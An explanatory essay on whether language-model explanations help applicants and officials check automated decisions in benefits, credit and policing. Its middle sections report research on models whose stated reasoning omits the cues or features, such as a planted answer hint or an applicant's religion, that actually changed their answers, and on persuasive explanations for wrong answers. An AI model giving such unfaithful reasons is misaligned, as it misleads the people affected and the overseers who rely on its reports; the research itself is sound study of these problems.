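# Whether model-generated explanations help people check automated decisions

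## What it takes to check an automated decision

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, or that an official makes on software's recommendation. Public agencies use them for benefits, taxes and policing, and lenders use them for credit. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a paragraph of reasons for any such decision, in ordinary language and at almost no cost. It is much less clear whether these explanations help an applicant or an official tell a right decision from a wrong one.

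Many of the examples come from food assistance in the United States. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, gives low-income households a monthly benefit to buy food. In California, SNAP is called CalFresh. The state supervises it and the counties run it, according to the California Department of Social Services' *CalFresh* page.

Someone who is refused a benefit like this first has to work out why. One in three people who apply for SNAP fail because they do not get through the process, not because they are ineligible, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*. An applicant should send a payslip if one is missing, or appeal if the agency has the wrong income on file, but if her income really is too high, she may have to wait until it falls. The official who reviews the refusal has to find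 out which facts the software used, whether the documents support them, which rule it applied, and whether that rule covers this household. The applicant knows her own circumstances but probably not the regulations, which the official can look up. The official knows her circumstances only from the file.

Blake reported in Newsweek (*SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*) that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have all bought AI tools that flag possible errors in SNAP cases. Michigan's tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months, and the state has not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. Officials in the three states say that caseworkers, the agency staff who decide eligibility, still make every decision. Their involvement is only reassuring if they can spot a bad flag. An earlier Michigan system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in two years, and when the state reviewed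 22,000 of its fraud findings, 93% involved no fraud.

### Who writes the reasons, and about what

When an official asks a language model whether a claim should succeed, the model may give reasons with its recommendation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call these reasons self-explanations. They argue that a model generates them by the same process as the recommendation, without access to information about how that process went. Separate tests are therefore needed to find out whether the reasons match what led to the recommendation.

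In other cases a statistical model makes the prediction and a language model only translates the explanation into prose. It usually translates feature attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each input moved the prediction. SHAP, a common method, calculates them by averaging an input's contribution over all possible combinations of the inputs. The translation is useful because a loan applicant can do very little with a SHAP value of +0.135. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) took people who had received unfavorable predictions about credit, promotion, schooling or law school, gave five language models the three largest SHAP values for each person, and had the models write the explanations. The explanation for one applicant was that the requested repayment period of 48 months was far above the average of about 18 months among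 approved applicants.

The researchers could check each narrative against the recorded SHAP values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction of an input's effect right 98.6% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 71.2%. In 86% of the mistakes, the narrative presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. In the German credit data, for instance, having no checking account helped the applicant. But no applicant would think to question a letter that gives the lack of a checking account as the reason for a refusal, because it sounds sensible. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore call errors like this plausible falsehoods.

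In the remaining arrangement, ordinary software applies the written eligibility rules and a language model explains the result. PolicyEngine, an open-source calculator that covers SNAP and hundreds of other programmes, has a feature of this sort, which Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code Demos* describes as turning detailed calculations into clear explanations. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 language models on this task, with SNAP's rules among those encoded. In some runs, the model saw only the request and the decision, not the policy it had to explain. Unlike in the other arrangements, anyone with the rules and the facts can work out exactly why the software refused a request and check the model's explanation against those reasons.

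### Cause, justification and recourse

Suppose a benefit has an income limit of $2,000 a month and a rule that a lodger's wages do not count. Ana earns $1,700 and rents a room to a lodger who earns $900. The software adds the two figures, gets $2,600, and rejects her application.

The cause of Ana's refusal was that the software counted the lodger's wages. A justification is the legal grounds that make a decision permissible, whatever caused it. Ana's refusal has no justification, because she qualifies when her income is calculated correctly. Recourse is a change the person could make that would alter the decision. Ana has some recourse, since the software would approve her if she made the lodger leave, but she would then lose the lodger's rent because of a software error.

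So an explanation can correctly tell Ana what she would have to change to be approved without showing her that she should not have to change anything. A person the agency rightly refused needs this information about recourse, but a person it wrongly refused needs to see that the justification fails. An agency that wants to repair its software needs to know what caused the decision. A single sentence, such as "your household income is above the limit", can seem to meet all three needs.

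In welfare cases, checking a decision is usually treated as a legal question. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, argue that agencies are held accountable through the explanations they give applicants rather than through access to a model's internals. These explanations serve as the legal justifications that applicants contest. A legally sound explanation may still not be useful to an applicant, who could fix the one problem it names and then find that another rule also bars her.

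### Convincing, faithful and right

An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it reports the factors that produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the two should be kept separate. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all in this situation.

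Reading an explanation closely does not reveal whether it is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will misdescribe what the model did on some inputs, and the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for its intended use.

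A decision can be wrong even when its explanation is perfectly faithful. If Ana's letter gave the reason as "household income of $2,600, including $900 earned by a lodger", it would describe exactly what happened inside the software, but the refusal would still be wrong.

It also works the other way round. Ben applies for the same benefit and earns $2,400, so he does not qualify. Suppose that a statistical model recommended refusal because of his postcode, and that a language model, asked to supply reasons, wrote that his income exceeded $2,000. The explanation is unfaithful. The refusal is right, the stated ground is good law, and an official with Ben's payslip can confirm it in a minute. (The postcode is still a scandal, and the letter conceals it. The next applicant from Ben's street may earn $1,500.)

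Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to explain its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, but users will still make better decisions with them, because the explanations look less sensible when the answer is wrong. An experiment in which people decide better with explanations therefore shows that the explanations were useful, but not whether they faithfully reflected how the system reached its answers.

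### The argument from verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide a case to the extent that it lets them verify the recommendation.

Their example is a maze. An AI system is asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes. A person given only that answer can either trust it blindly or solve the maze themselves, in which case the AI has saved no work. If the system also draws its path, the person can trace the line from entrance to exit, and if it never crosses a wall, the answer is right. It doesn't matter how the system found the path or how often it is wrong about other mazes.

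In the class of problems that computer scientists call NP, a proposed solution, or certificate, is quick to check even if it was very slow to find. Fok and Weld use the example of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. Similarly, the work of checking a path through a maze grows only with the length of the path.

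A certificate can make even a very inaccurate AI system useful. In another of their examples, a system sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognise every correct answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone can accept those correct answers and classify the remaining images unaided, which raises their accuracy to 82% (10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%).

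Fok and Weld examined a table of earlier experiments for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. They judged that the explanations in 24 of the 29 entries, including two on lending and pretrial detention, did not allow verification. In 21 of those 24, the team did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three, it did just as well when people saw only recommendations and confidence scores. All five entries with verifiable explanations showed complementary performance. The split is striking, but it is slightly weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the experiments' results had been published. A prediction made beforehand would count for more.

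Few decisions come with a certificate, partly because the usual explanations describe how the system reached its answer. Fok and Weld show a film review in which an AI system has highlighted the praise for the special effects and concluded that the review is positive. The praise is real, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, and only someone who reads the whole review finds that out. A recommendation may also be right when its explanation is visibly bad, and a reader who notices the bad reasoning then has to solve the case from scratch. Other questions have no answer to verify yet. Two borrowers with identical applications can get identical predictions, and no explanation written on the day of the decision could show that one would repay and the other default.

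Benefit eligibility is a better candidate for checking through explanations than most of the tasks in the table, because the law and the facts settle the answer. In the benefit rules that Arunkumar V encoded, any one disqualifying condition is enough for a refusal. A refusal letter that names the condition and the fact behind it is therefore close to a certificate, since the reader can check it by looking up the rule and a document such as a payslip. An approval has no equally short certificate, because it requires that none of the disqualifying conditions apply. Similarly, in the maze task, a path that runs through a wall shows that the explanation is bad, but not whether another path exists.

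Ana's letter shows how a near-certificate can fail. The limit it cites is real and the arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer who does not know the lodger rule will wrongly confirm the refusal. This fits Fok and Weld's account, in which people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a correct one.

But a caseworker who learned the lodger rule years ago and has not thought about it since may remember it when she reads "including $900 earned by a lodger." Ana herself might read the same line and object that the lodger moved out in March. The letter reminds the caseworker of a rule, or shows Ana a wrong fact that only she could know was wrong, though it verifies nothing in either case. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can reveal a fatal flaw, as when a system that diagnoses lung cancer highlights a spot outside the lung, but they think such cases are rare.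 They may be less rare in benefits offices, where errors often come from a single wrong figure or a forgotten exception.

One could stretch the theory to cover these cases, since Fok and Weld say that verification comes in degrees and that drawing 90% of the path through a maze would probably still help. But if every useful hint counts as partial verification, the theory becomes nearly circular, because any explanation that helps would count as verifiable. The theory is more informative if a verifiable explanation is one that lets a reader confirm the decision with less work than deciding the case from scratch. By that standard, the letter that jogged the caseworker's memory was useful but not verifiable, and its usefulness depended on who read it.

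Fok and Weld hold that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single isolated decision, but Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Ben's case favours Fok and Weld, because his payslip confirms the refusal whatever the software was doing. Ana's case favours Herrewijnen and colleagues, because the mention of the lodger helps only if it accurately describes what the software did. If a language model had invented another plausible reason, the caseworker would have checked the wrong thing. Faithfulness matters most for wrong decisions, which nobody can identify in advance.

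### Counting what a reviewer adds

Reliance means following a recommendation, and researchers measure it by what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the usual definitions: over-reliance is accepting wrong recommendations, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. How much a person relies on a system is a poor guide to how well they use it, because it doesn't show whether the recommendations they followed were right.

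Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 are right. A reviewer accepts or rejects each one, and rejecting it means taking the opposite answer. The number of right outcomes goes up from 80 by one for each wrong recommendation the reviewer rejects, and down by one for each right one.

| The reviewer accepts | Errors caught | Right answers overturned | Right outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
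| everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 70% of right and wrong alike | 6 | 24 | 62 |
| 85% of right and wrong alike | 3 | 12 | 71 |
| 90% of the right, 40% of the wrong | 12 | 8 | 84 |

Suppose a reviewer accepts 70% of a system's decisions without written explanations and 85% with them. Correct outcomes rise from 62 to 71 out of 100, and a researcher could truthfully report that explanations improved decisions. But the reviewer now catches three errors instead of six. Outcomes improved because the explanations led the reviewer to accept more decisions from a system that is usually right, and accepting all of them would have produced even better results. Fok and Weld suspect that something similar happened in a group of studies where explanations raised people's accuracy but never above the system's own.

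Discernment is the rate at which people accept right recommendations minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. It is 50 percentage points for the reviewer in the last row (90% minus 40%) and zero in the other rows. A reviewer without discernment can at best match the system, by accepting everything. Even some discernment may not be enough to match it. Someone who accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones has a discernment of 40 points but gets 76 right outcomes, four fewer than the system alone.

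The same amount of reliance can therefore lead to very different results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the lowest and highest possible accuracy for each level of reliance. In the example above, a reviewer who follows 80 of the 100 recommendations could get anywhere from 60 to 100 outcomes right, depending on which 20 they reject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same number of recommendations but picks the ones where the system has the greatest advantage over human judgment. Any gap between their results comes from the person accepting the wrong recommendations, not from accepting too many or too few.

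Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches how often the system is right. A reviewer who correctly believes that a system is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but that belief doesn't help them tell which recommendations are right. If they act on it by accepting 80% of the recommendations at random and rejecting the rest, an average of 68 out of 100 outcomes will be right.

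Fok and Weld argue against judging people's reliance on a system by outcomes. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, they say, deferring to the system is sensible even on the one occasion when it is wrong. They would instead judge whether people defer when the system can be expected to do better. This is a fair way to judge a reviewer, but it doesn't help Ana, because a reviewer who always defers to a system that is usually right follows a defensible strategy and never catches the error in her case.

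Researchers need to count how often people follow a system's advice, because asking people how much they trust the system is not a reliable substitute. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 300 people judged whether 15 students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI system that was wrong about four of the students. The trust participants reported in a questionnaire afterwards correlated only weakly with how often they had followed the advice.

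## Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that moved it

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something in the prompt and seeing whether the model's answer changes. They then check whether the stated reasons mention what was changed in the prompt.

### Planting a cue

In the most common version of the test, a researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. She then asks the question again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model doesn't switch to C, she sets the case aside. If it does, the cue probably caused the switch, and she checks whether the model's stated reasons mention the professor. The disclosure rate is the share of these switches for which the stated reasons mention the cue.

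Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they showed that suggested answers and patterns in the position of the right option swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. Those explanations were chains of thought, the step-by-step text a model generates before its answer. Reasoning models, developed since then, produce much longer ones. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of cue in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not evidence of a more faithful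 one.

Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the same six kinds of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it varied almost as much by kind of cue as by model.

| Planted cue | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
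| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The letter that an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key from unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The two cues with the lowest rates are the ones a benefits office could easily produce by accident. A caseworker gives the model a cue if she asks it to review a claim and adds that her supervisor thinks it should fail. A file that records last year's refusal also contains a cue.

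These percentages depend heavily on how disclosure is counted. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue, which gave a disclosure rate of 53.9% for the professor's opinion. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale phrases and accepted any match, gave 97.3%. In much of the reasoning, the models seem to have mentioned the professor without presenting his opinion as the reason for their answer. Young also found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, and attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

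The newest measurements cover stronger models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model got 60 graduate-level science questions that it had already answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. The researchers counted how often a model chose the cued answer without acknowledging the cue, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no cue present, which allows for switches that happen by chance. When the cue simply stated an answer, the excess ran from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. (These are shares of all the questions, so they are not comparable with Young's rates, which are shares of the answers that moved.)

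Other cues in the same study had to be calculated, for instance by converting letters to numbers, adding them and taking the remainder after division by four. For most models, the rate of following a cue without disclosing it then fell close to the baseline. A model that has to write out a calculation leaves a trace of it, though Dhoot and colleagues also found models writing out calculations when they did not need to. This is reassuring about elaborate schemes, but less so about benefits decisions, where a postcode, a surname or a supervisor's opinion can act as a cue without any calculation.

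Whether a model's reasoning discloses the influence of a cue also depends on where the cue comes from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's leanings, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, either in the user's message or as the same text in a document fetched by a software tool. Every model's reasoning was less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the text came from the tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Disclosure was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. An assistant that reads case files would get most of its information through tools and from raw documents. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed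 the gap between tool and user cues for only seven of them, and for some of those seven it did so by reducing disclosure of cues in the user's message.

Most of these figures describe the chain of thought, which an applicant or a caseworker may never see. Young searched the final answers separately for words such as "professor" and found an acknowledgment of the cue in about 28.6% of them, compared with 87.5% of the chains of thought. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0% and 93%. The prompts asked the models to select an answer, not to justify it, so there was little reason for the final answers to mention the cue. But a letter drafted from an answer that omits the cue would omit it too.

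### Factors that nobody planted

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also reason unfaithfully on ordinary questions, which come without an answer key. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning in decisions about loans, hiring and university admissions. Their software proposed features that might affect the decisions. For each one, it wrote two versions of every application, meant to differ only in that feature, and compared the decisions of seven models. It reported a feature only if the decisions shifted by more than chance would explain and if, among cases where the decision changed, no more than 30% of the explanations cited the feature.

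Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, the model rejected one applicant, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across cases where changing the religion changed the decision, religion appeared as a reason in 12.4% of the explanations. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models approved formally written applications more often than informal ones, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, again mostly without giving writing style as a reason.

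These shifts are small, and some of the features may be legitimately relevant to the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that the paired applications may sometimes differ in more than the intended feature. But an official who reads one file at a time would see only a correct figure and a sensible argument about it, so she would have no way to notice the shifts.

### What a missing cue proves

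In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that cue tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A few sentences cannot include everything that went into an answer. The cue may have been one of several influences, and an explanation that omits it may still describe the others accurately.

To support this, the researchers replaced each explanation that had left out the cue with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers then changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the text had influenced some of the answers. They also ran the same questions many times. With 16 attempts, the small model gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases, which suggests that the omissions were partly due to brevity. But the small models hardly ever mentioned cues in the metadata or formatting, no matter how many attempts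 the researchers made.

In their most interesting experiment, Zaman and Srivastava took the chain of thought that a model had produced with the cue present, checked that it did not mention the cue, and put it into a prompt that had no cue. The cued answer still became more likely. They take this as evidence that the chain of thought shapes the answer and is not just made up afterwards. That seems right, but it should worry an official more, because the cue had influenced the reasoning, which still read like an ordinary argument.

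The test keeps only the cases where the answer moved to the cued option. Once researchers have allowed for chance, the remaining answers would have been different without the cue, so the cue was decisive even if other factors contributed. It is fair to call an explanation incomplete if it leaves out a minor consideration, but that description doesn't help the reader if the explanation leaves out the one that changed the outcome. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly say that the gap undermines oversight whether or not the omission is deliberate.

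A high disclosure rate has its own limit, since it covers only the cues that researchers thought to plant.

### Altering the case

Another test changes the factor that the explanation does cite. If a letter gives low income as the reason for a refusal, a researcher can raise the income, leave everything else alone, and run the case again. If the refusal stands even with a very high income, income was probably not the reason.

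Herrewijnen and colleagues think that such tests are unreliable for language models. A model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and removing a comma can be enough to change an answer. It may still label a text as positive after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling, because it falls back on what it learned in training. Altered text can also be so odd that the model refuses to answer. The tests can also miss real reasons, because an application refused on two sufficient grounds would still be refused if either were removed. Passing the test shows only that the cited factor matters. In the loan example, the debt ratio would very likely pass, because a much lower ratio would have got the applicant approved, but the explanation would still omit religion.

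Counterfactual simulatability is a test of whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to altered cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases about matters such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. A second model, the predictor, saw the first case, the answer to it and the altered case. It then guessed the answer to the altered case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the improvement divided by the room for improvement:

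score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations did help predict their decisions. But for between 5% and 15% of the explanations, all five predictors were still wrong about the altered case. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

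Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes achieved roughly nine-tenths of the original score, so the predictors could have learned most of what they did from another model's explanation. The remaining 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points suggest that models have some access to their own criteria, which counts against the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues that they have none.

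The predictors were language models, and people might do better or worse. The score is also an average, so an official cannot use it to tell whether a particular letter is misleading. Mayne and colleagues prefer this test to planted cues partly because they expect cues to stop influencing better models. In the October 2026 results, cues still influenced GPT-5.5.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

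Unfaithful explanations would do less harm if people could tell when the answer was wrong, but an explanation can make a wrong answer look right. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2025) called this effect adversarial helpfulness. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Rankel and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that have shown that people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

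*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports a study of how explanations affected 205 participants' trust. Each participant saw 40 exam questions with an AI system's answer and an explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had prompted a language model to argue for them persuasively. Participants said they based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation, and those ratings averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

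On easy questions, participants gave wrong answers a trust rating of 3.69 and right ones 4.98, but on hard questions they trusted the wrong answers slightly more. They were fairly good at telling the two apart in law and social science (3.92 for wrong answers, 5.04 for right ones), but in medicine and biology they trusted the wrong answers more (5.10 against 4.76). The explanations that best preserved trust in a wrong answer tended to combine citations or statistics with a neutral tone.

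The experiment probably overstates the danger of an ordinary mistaken explanation, because Fan and colleagues designed their mistaken explanations to persuade and discarded the ones that seemed least trustworthy. It also measured trust, not reliance. The participants who went by their own knowledge presumably knew something about the subject, but telling an applicant to do the same won't help if she has never heard of the rule.

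### Judging explanations by their use

Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, a property they call actionability. A language model might put a technical explanation into plain words, with a separate check for distortions, or several models might argue different sides of a question. A model might also supply arguments without making the decision. In their medical example, the model sets out the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the doctor decides. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose experiments that compare people's accuracy, speed and harmful overrides with and without the explanations. Their paper is an opinion piece and reports no experiments.

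This position combines the claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation with the claim that the value of these arguments does not lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion. The two are in some tension, but both can be true if they are about different kinds of text. A reader can check the sentence "Ben's income is over the limit" against his payslip and the rule, and it doesn't matter why the model produced it. The sentence "The software refused Ben because of his income" is a report about the software, and it is useful only if it is true. Refusal letters usually mix the two kinds of statement.

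### Whether public decisions need the real reason

Suppose a city used the model from the loan example to run a hardship-loan scheme, and a rejected applicant appealed. The official handling the appeal reads that the debt ratio was too high. She finds that the figure is correct, agrees that it is high, and confirms the refusal. She has carefully checked the stated reason but not whether it determined the decision, so she misses that an applicant with the same ratio and a different religion got a loan.

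A lawyer might reply that a reviewer who checks the stated grounds is checking the right thing. Administrative law requires a decision to rest on adequate grounds, but does not normally require an account of what caused it. Human officials can also be influenced by tiredness, haste or irritation that the file doesn't record. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court said that a court may not reject an agency's stated reasons simply because the agency might also have had unstated ones. On this view, what happened inside the model doesn't matter if the stated ground is legally valid and the facts support it.

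This is a good answer when the rules leave no choice, as in Ben's case. He did not qualify, so any correct decision would have been a refusal, and the model's bad reasons did not harm him. The official must still check the rules and documents to confirm that he did not qualify, because the model's explanation is not evidence of that.

Confirming a model's stated reason is much less useful where the law leaves room for judgment. A high debt ratio may be an adequate ground for refusing a loan, but a lender could also approve the same applicant because of a good repayment record. If the stated reason is compatible with either outcome, confirming it tells an official very little, and she needs to review whatever decided the case.

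The same goes for decisions about whom to investigate. Imagine a tool that flags food-assistance cases for audit and picks mostly households from one neighbourhood. Every audit that finds an overpayment has adequate grounds, and every letter explaining the finding may be accurate. Households elsewhere with the same errors get no letter, so checking the letters would not reveal that the tool had passed them over.

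Courts do not always uphold a decision just because there are adequate grounds for it. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Secretary of Commerce had said that he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting-rights law. The Supreme Court found that the evidence before him could support adding the question, but it sent the decision back because it concluded, partly from emails and testimony, that the stated reason was contrived. An agency that uses a language model has at best a chain of thought, which may omit the factor that mattered. Unlike the Court, though, the agency can change one line of the file and run the decision again to see whether the result changes.

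## Citizens who are given reasons: police advice, public decisions and tax refunds

People affected by an automated decision usually cannot change one line of their file and run the decision again, as an agency can. They have to decide whether to accept or dispute the result based on a letter or on-screen message and what they know about their own circumstances. Experiments on people in this position mostly measure whether reasons increase their trust in the decision, and reasons generally do. Few of these experiments could have shown whether people placed that extra trust in correct decisions.

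### Advice not to report a fraud

Since September 2019 the Dutch police have run an online tool for people who think an internet seller has cheated them. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the tool asks for any information missing from a fraud report, then advises people either to continue or to do something else, such as contacting a legal help desk. They can file the report whatever the advice. The police wanted such a tool because many reports turned out not to involve a crime. An official at the national fraud desk, quoted in Security Management's *Hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting*, put the number of reports at 42,000 a year and said that an officer eventually found no crime in about 10,000 of them.

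The tool runs on 43 defeasible rules (rules that hold unless an exception applies) rather than on a language model, according to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024).

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two experiments with a mock version of such a system. The first, with 717 participants, compared a procedural explanation (how the system arrives at its advice), a rationale (why it gave this advice) and a combination of the two. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested a directive explanation, which gives people specific instructions for getting the outcome they want. The researchers measured trusting beliefs, trusting intentions and trust-related behaviour, or roughly what people thought of the system, whether they were willing to rely on it and whether they followed its advice. Explanations of any form strengthened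 all three. The researchers suggest that citizens may be responding to the effort of explaining, regardless of what the explanation contains.

Accounts of the experiments differ on how much an explanation's content mattered. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021), an early summary, reports that explanations greatly increased trust, with little difference between types of explanation, and that giving people an alternative way to act had a small further effect. In Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, Nieuwenhuizen says that explaining the rationale had a substantial effect and explaining the procedure only a small one.

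The police acted on the second account. They asked Nieuwenhuizen to rewrite every message that advises against reporting, and she added a specific reason to each, for instance that the police list the web shop as trustworthy, or that the buyer has not waited long enough. Under the old messages, 72% of the people who got this advice filed a report anyway. In the experiment, the figure for messages with a reason was 9.4%. The comparison favours the new messages, because the 72% comes from real users who believed they had lost money and the 9.4% from survey participants, but the difference is still very large.

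But Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues explain that every participant in the experiments saw the same recommendation. Participants therefore had no chance to show that they could tell good advice from bad.

### Following good advice and bad

An experiment with a single piece of advice cannot measure trust calibration or discernment, because it does not vary whether the system is right. The same rise in trust would be an improvement if the tool were right 95% of the time but a danger if it were right 40% of the time. Measuring discernment requires acceptance rates for both right and wrong advice, and the police experiments could provide only one of these.

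Suppose the tool advises 10,000 people a year not to report, is wrong about 1,000 of them, who are victims of fraud, and the two percentages above apply to victims and non-victims alike. Under the old messages, 28% follow the advice, so 2,520 people rightly drop their reports and 280 victims wrongly drop theirs. Under the new ones, 90.6% follow it, so the police avoid another 5,634 pointless reports and another 626 victims give up. The new messages lead to far more right outcomes, but discernment is zero under both sets of messages because people follow wrong advice as often as right advice.

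It might not turn out like that. A victim who reads that she has not waited long enough can look up the date of her order, and if she paid two months ago she will see that the advice is wrong. People given that reason might therefore file more often when the advice is wrong than when it is right. A victim who reads that the police list the shop as trustworthy has little she can check, because she doesn't know how the shop got on the list, and she may well conclude that the police know better. So some of the new messages could help people catch errors while others discourage valid complaints, and the experiments would have recorded both effects as higher trust. To find out, the researchers would have had to give some participants the wrong advice.

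Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, set out to measure whether trust was appropriate, meaning neither too high nor too low for the system. They asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience to work with a simulated AI assistant that predicts where crimes are likely to happen. Participants also had notes like those officers use, such as a diary entry about the alleyways past offenders had escaped through. They saw the assistant's choice of location either with no explanation or with one in text, pictures or both. The text came from a sentence template, not a language model, and gave the assistant's confidence, each factor's percentage contribution and a similar past case.

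The officers who got text and pictures together reported more trust but did not make better decisions. No form of explanation led to appropriate trust in either group, and participants often showed confirmation bias, favouring what fitted their existing views. The 12 officers were spread over four conditions, about three in each, so their results are weak evidence about police officers in general.

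### Letters about daycare, university and refugees

The police advice left the choice with the citizen. When an agency decides for her, she can only accept the result or contest it, and her choice may depend on whether she feels the agency treated her fairly. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how giving reasons affects this feeling of fair treatment. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each read about three cases: an asylum seeker who wants to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who applies for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate who applies for a master's programme in psychology.

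The decision letters came in five versions. In the daycare case, all five told the mother, Ms L, that the city could not offer her child a place. One version gave no reason. Another added only that the allocation followed the applicable regulations, which Henning and Langenbach call a placebo because it explains nothing. A third gave the general rule that allocation depends on the capacity of the chosen centres. The remaining two gave the rule and applied it to her case. The causal version said that the centres she had chosen had no places, while the counterfactual version said that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further from home. Some participants saw a letter signed by an official, and the others saw an unsigned letter stating that the decision was fully automated.

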